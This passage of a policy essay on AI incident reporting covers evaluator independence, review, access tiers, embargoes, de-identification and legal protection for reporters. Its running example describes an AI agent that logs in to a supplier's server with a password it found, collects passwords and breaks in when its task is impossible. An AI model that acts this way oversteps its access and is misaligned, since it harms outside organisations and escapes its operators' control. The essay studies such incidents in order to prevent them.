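A week before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the participating companies a draft, explicitly for notice rather than approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies supplied. But for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff.

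OpenAI's power over the Hugging Face report fell between the two, since it could remove only non-public information. But almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so a company could use this right to remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion and make it look weak. The authors' main protection against this was their statement about redactions at the top of the report.

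Such statements have limits. METR acknowledges that its *Frontier Risk Report* omits some interesting details that supported its key claims, without a note in the text or a qualification in the statement. Readers could therefore see all the conclusions without knowing that some of the evidence was missing.

A published evaluation should list what was cut in review. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published evaluation of GPT-5 left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts didn't affect the conclusions or tone, and considered such a review reasonable for a public post that was not meant as formal oversight. That is a fair defence, but many readers won't distinguish such a post from formal oversight, and few will find a forum comment.

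Companies can influence a text without any formal rights over it. Wijk and colleagues changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR similarly admits that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

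An evaluator that depends on invitations will feel this pressure even if its contract gives the developer no veto. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations, which would reduce the pressure for serious incidents. Evaluators can also test a public model without its developer's involvement, as METR did with DeepSeek-R1, but they have no access to internal logs when they do.

METR discloses these arrangements in unusual detail, so it would be unfair to conclude that its work is less independent than that of evaluators who disclose nothing. A reasonable minimum for any evaluator is to publish who saw the draft, what changes those people could make, which ones they made, and whether they could have stopped publication.

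### How much review each format needs

No common standard sets how much review each of the five formats should get. The scheme below is an untested inference from the evidence in this section.

| Format | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Incident record | An editor checks the fields and sources and marks doubtful entries | Anyone can propose a correction, and an editor decides |
| Notification | The sender checks only that the essential facts are there | The authority asks questions and checks the logs |
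| Confidential registry | An analyst clarifies the report and removes identifying or dangerous details | The reporter can add facts, and the registry corrects its published lessons |
| Rapid incident report | Affected parties have two days to correct facts, and a security specialist screens the text | An independent reviewer checks the logs in serious cases |
| Research note | An outside specialist checks the method and counts, and the developer has a week to correct facts | Other teams add repeat tests and criticism |

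Notifications need the least review before release because the recipient can ask questions and the public usually doesn't see them. Two days should be enough for the parties in a rapid incident report to review it, since the developer should have already told them about the event. If they need longer to establish a cause, the author can publish the confirmed facts first and label the cause as unknown.

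Research notes can usually wait a little longer for review before release than incident reports can. They often contain rates that other people will apply to new situations, so a mistake in the method can do more damage than a wrong time of day in an incident report. Small teams could reduce the effort of review by checking each other's notes. If a note reveals an urgent flaw, its author should warn the developer at once, without waiting for the review to finish.

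### Labels, corrections and withdrawals

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears with a list of the organisation's past assessments, each labelled "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The labels are helpful, but "Partnership" could mean that the developer only supplied access or that it had to approve the full text.

The label "reviewed" is not very informative, because a report can pass one check and miss another. A better label would give the result of each check, such as "supplier confirmed facts on 3 March; only the developer has checked the logs; screening complete; version 2". It should also note if the supplier did not reply, so that readers do not mistake silence for agreement.

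METR (2026) kept a good correction history for its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of models automating AI research. It published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised a further update if changes to Anthropic's final public text materially affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic's planned revisions and what changed afterwards.

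Authors can fix spelling without a notice, but any change to a fact, a count, a cause or who was responsible should have a dated explanation. They should send that explanation to everyone who received the first version, including the databases that copied it. If editors merge two incident records, the retired number should redirect to the surviving record so that earlier citations still work.

Authors should say why they are withdrawing a report, because how readers should respond depends on the reason. If an author withdraws a report because it exposed a vulnerability, the event still happened, and the author can publish a safer version. If the evidence was wrong, people should stop citing the event. Suppose the supplier discovers that one of its employees, not the agent, used the password. The author should withdraw the report but keep its page, with the explanation at the top. If the author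 deleted the page, databases might go on listing an incident that never happened.

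## Who may see a report, and when

A report can pass every check and still contain details that some readers should not have. Suppose again that a developer's agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it found. An engineer at the developer notices and writes a full account, which could expose six things.

| What needs protecting | In this example | Main measure | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
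| The reporter | The engineer's name and shift | Removal | A person to ask for more detail |
| Users in transcripts | A customer's medical bill that the agent had open | Removal or paraphrase | Some of the context |
| The affected organisation | The supplier | A coarser category, such as "a software company" | The supplier's customers cannot tell that they are at risk |
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained the agent | Restricted access | A way to check the stated cause |
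| An unfixed weakness | The password, which still works | Delay | Time to protect themselves |
| A dangerous method | The exact steps the agent took | Restricted access, perhaps permanently | The means to repeat the test |

A registry can also combine many reports into totals. This suits frequent, minor events such as blocked logins, where readers learn little from a single case.

Some material should stay out of reports altogether. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that when a model generates child sexual abuse material, possessing the evidence may be a crime. Their reporting form includes a question about this near the start, and anyone who answers yes is referred to the proper authorities and cannot submit the material.

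### Anonymous, confidential and de-identified reports

Even the recipient of an *anonymous* report does not know who sent it, whereas the recipient of a *confidential* report knows but does not tell others. To *de-identify* a report is to remove the details that would reveal who was involved. NASA's aviation system, for example, receives confidential reports and publishes de-identified ones.

An anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it, for example if it includes the exact time of the login and only one engineer was on duty then.

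Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up impossible, yet people still fear reprisals in anonymous systems. Only 3 of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports: those of Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities.

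A good compromise is to let reporters stay anonymous but keep in touch with the developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends a system in which someone can submit a flaw anonymously and then work with the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. An account under a random name would be enough for this.

### Access tiers

Cybersecurity teams use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard set of labels for how far information may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. It has four labels, one of which also has a stricter version. The sender chooses the label, and could divide the password report among the labels like this.

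| Label | Who may have the information | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The engineer's name |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The working password, sent to the supplier |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | Traces of the login, sent to a security firm that can look for them in its clients' logs |
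| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A warning to other AI developers that agents may search shared files for passwords |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A public summary |

Recipients who want to share something more widely than its label allows need the sender's explicit permission. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022) notes that the labels are not legally binding, so they depend on trust. They are also not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public authority might have to release a document marked RED unless an exemption like California's applied.

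The labels do not hide who supplied the information. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, uses an extra tag for this, described in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2* and named after the Chatham House Rule for meetings. Recipients of a report with this tag must not reveal its source.

CISA's voluntary scheme already applies the protocol's labels to reports of security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, according to Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes for More Information Sharing*. But CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) excludes fairness and ethics, so the scheme would be the wrong place to report a biased hiring tool.

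Two of the protocol's definitions fit AI badly. Unless the sender of a GREEN report defines "community", the word means people in cybersecurity and defence, which could leave out many AI evaluators. "Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A business that builds an app on a developer's model would not normally be the developer's client, so the developer could not pass it an AMBER warning without permission. Senders of AI reports should therefore name the groups they want to reach.

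The labels also have no expiry date. A report marked RED during an emergency stays RED until the sender changes it, so it would be sensible to add a review date.

### Different information for different readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that who may see a piece of information should depend on its type. Details of how a developer trains and deploys its models would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards, including incidents and near-misses, would go to government, other developers and independent experts. In the password example, rival developers would learn what the agent did and which safeguard failed, but nothing about the model's design or training data.

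The proposal also divides information within government, so that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each receive what they need. Government bodies would see which developer sent a report, while other developers and the experts could receive a de-identified version.

Developers would get information only if they contributed some themselves. To make this commitment credible, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each developer pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. Requiring contributions gives developers a good incentive to share routine lessons, but it works poorly for urgent warnings, because a company that contributes nothing may still have the same faulty test environment as everyone else, and if its agents escape, people outside the company will suffer.

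Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a valuable capability. A developer could exploit this overlap by classing an embarrassing safety failure as a trade secret, which would keep it from rivals and experts.

The proposal does not name affected organisations or the public as recipients. The supplier whose server the agent entered would therefore need a separate right to hear about the incident, such as through the direct notice that the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends.

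### Embargoes and fallback dates

A report on a weakness may need to stay confidential only until someone fixes the weakness. In cybersecurity, *coordinated disclosure* means telling a product's maker about a vulnerability privately, and telling the public only after the maker has had enough time to deal with it. The private period is called an *embargo*. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar process for flaws in AI models, including flaws that are not security vulnerabilities.

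An embargo needs a *fallback date*, when the reporter will publish even if the maker has not fixed the problem. Otherwise the maker could prevent publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix. For vulnerabilities in ordinary software, CERT normally allows 45 days, and Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, allows 90.

It is harder to tell when a developer has fixed an AI flaw than a security flaw. Wei and Heim observe that security problems can often be patched, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to address in the model itself. If retraining reduces the rate of a dangerous answer from 20% of attempts to 2%, the developer may consider the flaw fixed while the reporter disagrees. The two should agree on a test at the start, such as no failures in 300 repeat runs, which would put the failure rate below about 1%.

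Many AI flaws also affect several companies. Longpre and Appel call these flaws *transferable*, because a weakness in one system is often present in similar ones. Suppose five developers share a flaw, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one would want an extension in about two-thirds of cases.

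If one developer is slow to fix a shared flaw, a reporter could use the fallback date to publish what the flaw does and which systems have it. The reporter could keep the exact inputs that trigger it private until a second date, or for longer if they would remain dangerous after a fix. Users of every affected system would then learn about the flaw without waiting for the slowest developer, whose users would be less exposed than if the report were published in full.

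Embargoes suit flaws much better than incidents. Once an AI agent has broken into a supplier's server, the supplier needs to know immediately, and the embargo should cover only details that would help someone repeat the break-in.

### A standard flaw report and its routing

At present, people who find a flaw either email it to the developer and never see it again, or post it on social media to shame the company, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard *AI Flaw Report*, which would contain:

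- the affected system and the relevant times;
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it;
- the policies it violates;
- tags that help recipients decide what to fix first;
- for harmful outputs, how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.

The report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to everyone who could help with a fix, such as the model's developer, the companies that host it and the makers of apps that use it. The center would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and help settle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how tags could automate the forwarding. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of a Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

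Routing matters because people usually report a problem to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Someone with a faulty AI app will probably contact the app's seller, which may be unable to fix the model behind it. A central office can route reports, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does. It accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency.

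FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a more modest version of the idea. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter chooses the recipients and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Reporters can also download the report and distribute it themselves.

FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it means the system cannot show when many people have reported the same flaw. A coordination centre with its own records could, though it would have to guard them very well.

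Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting channels and found that 9 permit public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. But they found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Only CERT and Google ask on their forms whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients need to know this because an embargo is useless if the details are already public. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

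### De-identification with few developers

Removing a developer's name from a report protects the developer only if readers cannot work out the name from what remains. The developers that fit a published description form its *anonymity set*, and *k* is the number of developers in it. If *k* is 5, readers who know nothing else have a one in five chance of guessing the right developer, and if *k* is 1, the description identifies the developer.

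Suppose a registry receives 40 reports in a year from five developers, and sorts them by developer, type of system (four types) and type of incident (four types). There are 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations, or *cells*, so the average cell contains half a report. If each report were equally likely to fall into any cell, about 24 of the 40 would each be the only report in their cell.

Publishers of statistics often set a *minimum cell size* and withhold any cell with fewer records. The table shows how many reports the registry could expect to publish under two possible minimums.

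| Details published | Cells | Average reports per cell | Published with a minimum of 3 | Published with a minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, system type and incident type | 80 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| System type and incident type | 16 | 2.5 | 28 | 9 |
| Incident type only | 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The 28 comes from the chance that the registry can publish any one report. With 16 cells and a minimum of 3 reports per cell, it can publish a report only if at least two of the other 39 fall into the same cell. The chance that none do is (15/16)³⁹, or about 8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39 × (1/16) × (15/16)³⁸, or about 21%. That leaves a chance of about 71% that the registry can publish the report, and 71% of 40 is about 28.

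The registry can therefore publish almost everything only if it reduces each report to one of four incident types. Readers would learn that each type occurred about ten times, which would hardly help an engineer prevent the next incident.

Real reports would cluster in a few common cells, so more of them would probably meet the minimum cell size than the table suggests. But the first report of a new kind of failure may well be alone in its cell, and it is the one other developers most need to read. So a minimum cell size is a bad rule for warnings, even if it works well for statistics.

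Even a large cell can have a small anonymity set, because all the reports in it may come from one developer. In the example with 16 cells, about seven would contain at least three reports, but only about five would contain reports from at least three developers. A registry should therefore count the developers in each cell as well as the reports.

Readers can use outside knowledge to narrow the set further. A developer reading about a rival's incident can rule itself out, which leaves at most four candidates. If only two of the five sell the type of system involved, *k* falls to 2, and if one of those two publicly paused its tests that week, most readers will guess that the report is about that developer. Kolt and colleagues add that the choice of evaluations can reveal which developer ran them.

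A registry therefore cannot promise frontier developers that rivals won't recognise a detailed record. It can still publish the lesson, such as advice to check test machines for a live internet connection, without describing the event. De-identification should work much better for the thousands of businesses that use agents, since many would fit the same description.

### How much detail to release

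Pustozerova and colleagues want categories broad enough to protect companies, but accept that the categories must still separate agent incidents that differ in important ways. They suggest that the level of detail could depend on whether a report is for the public, for someone trying to reproduce the event, or for a court. This is better than using one level of detail for everyone, because an investigator may need the full log while the public needs only a page.

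They also mention *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to published totals so that no single report changes them much. At one common setting, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That would hardly matter in a total of 200 but would overwhelm cells that average half a report.

Even totals can leak information. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the rules for release could submit reports designed to reveal information about a competitor. Suppose a registry publishes a count only if it includes at least five reports, and a company files four false reports of the same kind of incident. If the count is published, the company knows that somebody else reported a similar incident. Checking who sends reports would make this harder, but a registry that accepts anonymous reports cannot check every sender.

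Too little protection can also reduce what people learn, because companies that fear exposing their trade secrets may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation law, which makes some reports compulsory and requires de-identification, as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter.

### The public's interest in knowing

Measures that protect a company's secrets can also protect it from deserved criticism. Wei and Heim cite cases in which manufacturers used confidential settlements and broad court orders to hide product defects from the public. Someone who settled a claim might know about one failure without knowing there were hundreds.

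An AI registry could hide a pattern in the same way. If one developer sent 30 of the 40 reports in the example, a table of incident types could look the same as if all five developers had sent eight each. With only that table, customers could not avoid the worst product, and voters could not judge whether the law was too weak.

An authority that knows the names may be able to act on the public's behalf, and there is some evidence for this. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But this finding may not apply to a registry that can only advise, because an attorney general can sue. The public also cannot tell whether an authority has ignored the reports it received.

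Setting an end date for secrecy is a more convincing reply. A registry could announce immediately that a certain type of event had occurred, then publish a fuller summary after the fix or on the fallback date. De-identified records could follow once a year. With forty reports a year, a monthly batch would contain only about three, so an annual batch would hide each one much better. The registry should also publish how many reports it is withholding, with a reason and a review date for each.

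Delaying publication works well for weaknesses that somebody will fix and for trade secrets that will lose their value. It helps little with a user's medical details or a method that will still be dangerous in ten years, so the public version should leave those out.

Even with timed release, readers would not learn that one developer had sent 30 of the 40 reports. The registry could name the developer when an incident harmed outsiders and keep the name confidential for near-misses. Naming the developer that reported the most near-misses would be a mistake, because that developer may just have searched its logs more carefully than the others.

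## Legal protection for those who report

Releasing a report in stages can keep its details from the public, but a court or regulator may still demand the full version. In the earlier example, a developer's agent logged in to a supplier's server with a password it had found. Suppose this happened in May, and the engineer's account says, "We saw agents collecting passwords in March and put off the fix". Other developers could learn a lot from that sentence, but the supplier's lawyers could also use it against the developer.

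In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. To win a negligence case, the supplier would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The supplier could use the engineer's sentence to prove that the developer knew of the danger two months earlier. Nobody can sue over a blocked login, but if a later attempt succeeds, a near-miss report about the first one would show that the company had a warning.

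US evidence law protects a company that fixes a fault after an incident, because a plaintiff generally can't use the repair to prove negligence. Many courts do not extend this rule to the investigation that explained why the repair was necessary, so writing down the cause of a fault is legally riskier than fixing it.

Companies often try to avoid discovery by having lawyers direct the investigation, because communications with a lawyer for legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit are usually *privileged*, meaning the other side cannot demand them. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees and four regulators.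 A company that shares its report so that others can learn from it therefore risks losing the privilege.

Lawmakers in other fields have addressed the legal risks of reporting by limiting penalties, creating legal privileges, restricting what evidence courts may use, and protecting companies that share information with each other.

### Limited penalties in European aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft engineers and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours. In return, member states generally must not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that they learned about only from the report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report, and staff can complain to a national body if an employer does so. National criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of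 an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care.

Aviation specialists call this approach *just culture*. A 2004 guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group, describes it as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel encouraged to give safety information but know where acceptable behaviour ends. The guide distinguishes honest error, negligence, recklessness and deliberate violation. In AI work, a team that runs a test on a machine it wrongly believes to be offline has made an error, and may have been negligent if it should have checked. A team that knows the machine is online and runs the test anyway to save time is reckless. The guide also suggests asking whether an equally competent colleague would have done the same in the circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate.

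An identical rule would give much broader protection in AI, because it covers breaches that the state learned of "only" from the report. Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's internal tests, so the rule would protect the developer from penalties for nearly every inadvertent breach it reported.

### Privilege in American health care

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals send reports and analyses of medical errors to a government-listed *patient safety organisation*. Material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and sends to it is privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and neither can most regulators. A judge may allow its use in a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

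The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or other original records. If it did, a hospital could hide an embarrassing chart by attaching it to a report. An AI version would need the same exclusion for transcripts, tool logs and internal messages written before the investigation began.

Courts have disagreed with hospitals about which records the privilege covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court decided that records a hospital had to create under state law were not privileged, even if the hospital also sent them to a patient safety organisation. AI developers could have the same problem. If California requires a report on an incident and a federal law makes reports to a registry privileged, lawmakers will have to decide whether a document that serves both purposes is privileged.

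### Air-accident reports in court

US law bans the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in lawsuits for damages from that accident. The Board's regulations apply this ban to the report that contains its conclusions, including the probable cause. Plaintiffs may still use its investigators' factual reports.

A passenger suing over the Alaska Airlines door panel could therefore show the jury the investigators' evidence about the missing bolts, but not the Board's conclusion that Boeing's training and oversight were inadequate. The passenger would need an expert witness to make that case. Because the rule lets anyone read the full report, it is a good model for public incident reports, where a privilege that depends on secrecy would be useless.

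The arrangement works partly because the Board is independent and has its own powers to gather evidence. If the same rule covered a report that an AI developer wrote about itself, the developer could put its admissions in the conclusions and include little detail in the factual part. A law for AI would need to specify which facts a protected report must include.

### Sharing between companies

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other or with the federal government. The information can be technical signs of an attack, such as the address it came from or the weakness it used, or ways to defend against it. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) lists the main protections: limits on liability, limits on the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement,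 and a rule that sharing does not waive any existing privilege. The Act also protects competitors from antitrust claims when they exchange this information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*.

The liability protection covers sharing information about a breach, not the breach itself, so customers whose data an attacker stole can still sue over the theft. The Act probably covers only some AI incidents. An agent that breaks into a server may leave the same traces as a human intruder, and those traces should qualify for protection. The finding that the agent broke in because its task was impossible might not qualify, since it describes a model's behaviour more than an attack. The invented tip to the Philadelphia police threatened no computer system, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

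Companies also can't be sure how long the protection will last. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, came back on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

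### Employees and outside researchers

A rule that protects a company when it reports an incident may not protect the engineer who wrote the report. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

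But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the stolen password would not qualify, and neither would an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects many more workers, but only if they reasonably believe that someone broke the law, and most near-misses are not illegal. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, which leaves a similar gap. The simplest fix would be to protect any worker who reports an incident or near-miss in good faith to a named body, whether or not it was illegal or could have been catastrophic.

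Outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued, because AI companies' terms of service often prohibit testing that reveals flaws. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or close researchers' accounts over it (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both, because a closed account ends the research even without a lawsuit.

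Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy helps someone who tests whether an outsider can steal data from a chatbot. It less clearly applies to someone who tests whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

### What happened in Denmark

The best-known evidence that legal protection increases reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting *losses of separation* (when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow) because they feared punishment. Authorities had prosecuted controllers for such events. Sweden, with about as much civilian traffic, had considerably more reports.

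Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in May 2001, and the new system began that August. Air traffic controllers, pilots and others must report specified events, and receive immunity if they do so within 72 hours. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching a report's confidentiality is an offence. An employer can still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate, but only for safety, not as punishment.

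Advocates of just culture often cite the increase in reports after Denmark's new reporting law, from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. The guide by GAIN Working Group E also includes this comparison. The figures come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who was head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. In his paper in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents*, compiled by Hayhurst and Holloway (2003), he warns that the two years are not directly comparable, because controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, while the new law also required reports on many other events, such as equipment failures.

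| Reports | Before | After | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to Naviair | About 15 a year | 980 in the first year | The law added many new categories |
| Losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year, two years later | Other changes came at the same time |
| Flight reports to the regulator, mainly from pilots | Not given | Up more than 75% | Reporting also became compulsory |

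Losses of separation are the fair comparison, because controllers already had to report them before 2001. Those reports roughly tripled, which is far less than a 65-fold increase but still too much to be chance. The last row comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The regulator received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, were on air traffic, so Naviair's figure of 980 is believable.

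Even the tripling doesn't isolate the effect of immunity. Naviair's managers wrote to every controller in support of the system, and its investigators ran an extensive briefing campaign. A fatal runway collision in Milan that October may also have made controllers more willing to report. Denmark had no comparison group that stayed under the old rules, and some of the increase could have come from a real rise in losses of separation.

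An earlier episode gives better evidence on confidentiality, because no new duty to report can explain the change, although it is only one case. Christensen (2007), a director at the Danish regulator, recalls in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that a freedom-of-information request forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In the Netherlands, Moxon reported a 50% drop after the prosecution of three Amsterdam controllers over an incident in 1998. These accounts come mostly from aviation bodies that favoured protection, but all of them suggest that protection encourages reporting.

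The increase in Denmark also lasted. By March 2007, the regulator was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year on average, according to Christensen. Protection therefore probably increases reporting, at least when someone also explains the system to its users and acts on their reports. But the people who feared punishment in Denmark were individuals, so the evidence supports protecting individual engineers more strongly than it supports protecting AI developers.

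### The protection AI reporters have now

No law combines these protections for AI. The alliance behind the SAFE draft offers no safe harbour and relies instead on cybersecurity's existing culture of sharing threat information, according to Axios. That culture developed partly under the 2015 Act, which may expire in December and probably covers only some of what SAFE would collect.

The federal guidance of October 2026 does not mention privilege. The law firm writing in the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. It also expects the government's definitions of "control incident" and "near-miss" to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and discovery. A plaintiff could demand every document a company has labelled a "control near-miss", which gives the company a reason to avoid the label.

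The firm's advice is sensible for each company but bad for everyone else. If lawyers control the analysis, a company may share the timeline the guidance asks for but withhold its explanation of the cause, which other developers need most.

Kolt and colleagues propose that regulation protect AI developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends only a pilot of safe-harbour arrangements, to encourage candid, early reports. Whoever designs one will have to decide which kind of report it covers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which can produce mechanisms that suit none of them. Their legal needs also differ, since a developer that warns its rivals needs protection from antitrust liability, while one that notifies a regulator is more worried about a fine.

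### Negligence and victims

Opponents of safe harbours worry that companies would use them to escape the cost of their carelessness. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year to isolate its test machines and so prevent a 10% yearly chance of doing $50 million of damage to other companies. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so the developer should isolate the machines if it would have to pay for that damage. If it could escape liability by filing a report, it might leave them connected, and the victims would bear the loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accordingly treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

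GAIN Working Group E quotes legal writers who disagree about whether punishing negligence deters it. Some think the threat makes people take more care, while others reply that a negligent person is unaware of the risk and so arguably cannot be deterred. This reply is fairly persuasive for a tired controller who mishears a pilot, but much weaker for a company, which can respond to the threat of lawsuits by hiring more people to look for risks it doesn't yet know about.

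However, a safe harbour can protect the report without removing liability for the event. The facts can remain available to anyone who could have obtained them without the report. If the supplier sued over the stolen password, such a rule might work like this.

| Evidence or duty | Effect of the safe harbour |
|---|---|
| The supplier's server logs | None; the supplier can use them |
| The agent's transcripts and the developer's monitoring logs | None; the supplier can demand them |
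| The engineer's testimony about what happened | None; a court can require it |
| A message from March that postponed the fix | None; it existed before the report |
| The report to the registry and the registry's analysis | The supplier cannot use them in court |
| A deliberate decision to let the agents keep collecting passwords | No protection from penalties or damages |
| The developer's duty to notify and compensate the supplier | Unchanged |

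This reply answers most of the objection, but victims would still lose the developer's own analysis, which might have explained the logs in a paragraph. The logs may run to thousands of pages, and a small supplier may not be able to afford an expert to explain them. The duty to notify victims should therefore include a plain factual account that they can use in court.

A regulator who reads a protected report will know which logs to ask for. A law could bar regulators from using the report itself but let them follow its leads, or it could bar both. Barring both would make companies more candid, but a company could then report an event early to stop regulators from investigating it. For near-misses and hazards, where nobody needs compensation, barring both seems reasonable unless the company acted recklessly or deliberately. When an agent has harmed an outsider, regulators should be free to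 follow the leads.

Nobody knows whether such limited protection would change what AI companies report, which is a good reason to begin with the pilot that GovAI recommends. Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and a wider duty to report on the same day, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed. An AI pilot could avoid this problem by keeping the reporting rules fixed while it added the protection. It should also have auditors search a random sample of each company's logs for near-misses before and after the change. A rise in the share of those near-misses that companies had reported, say from two in ten to six in ten, would be much better evidence than a rise in the number of reports.
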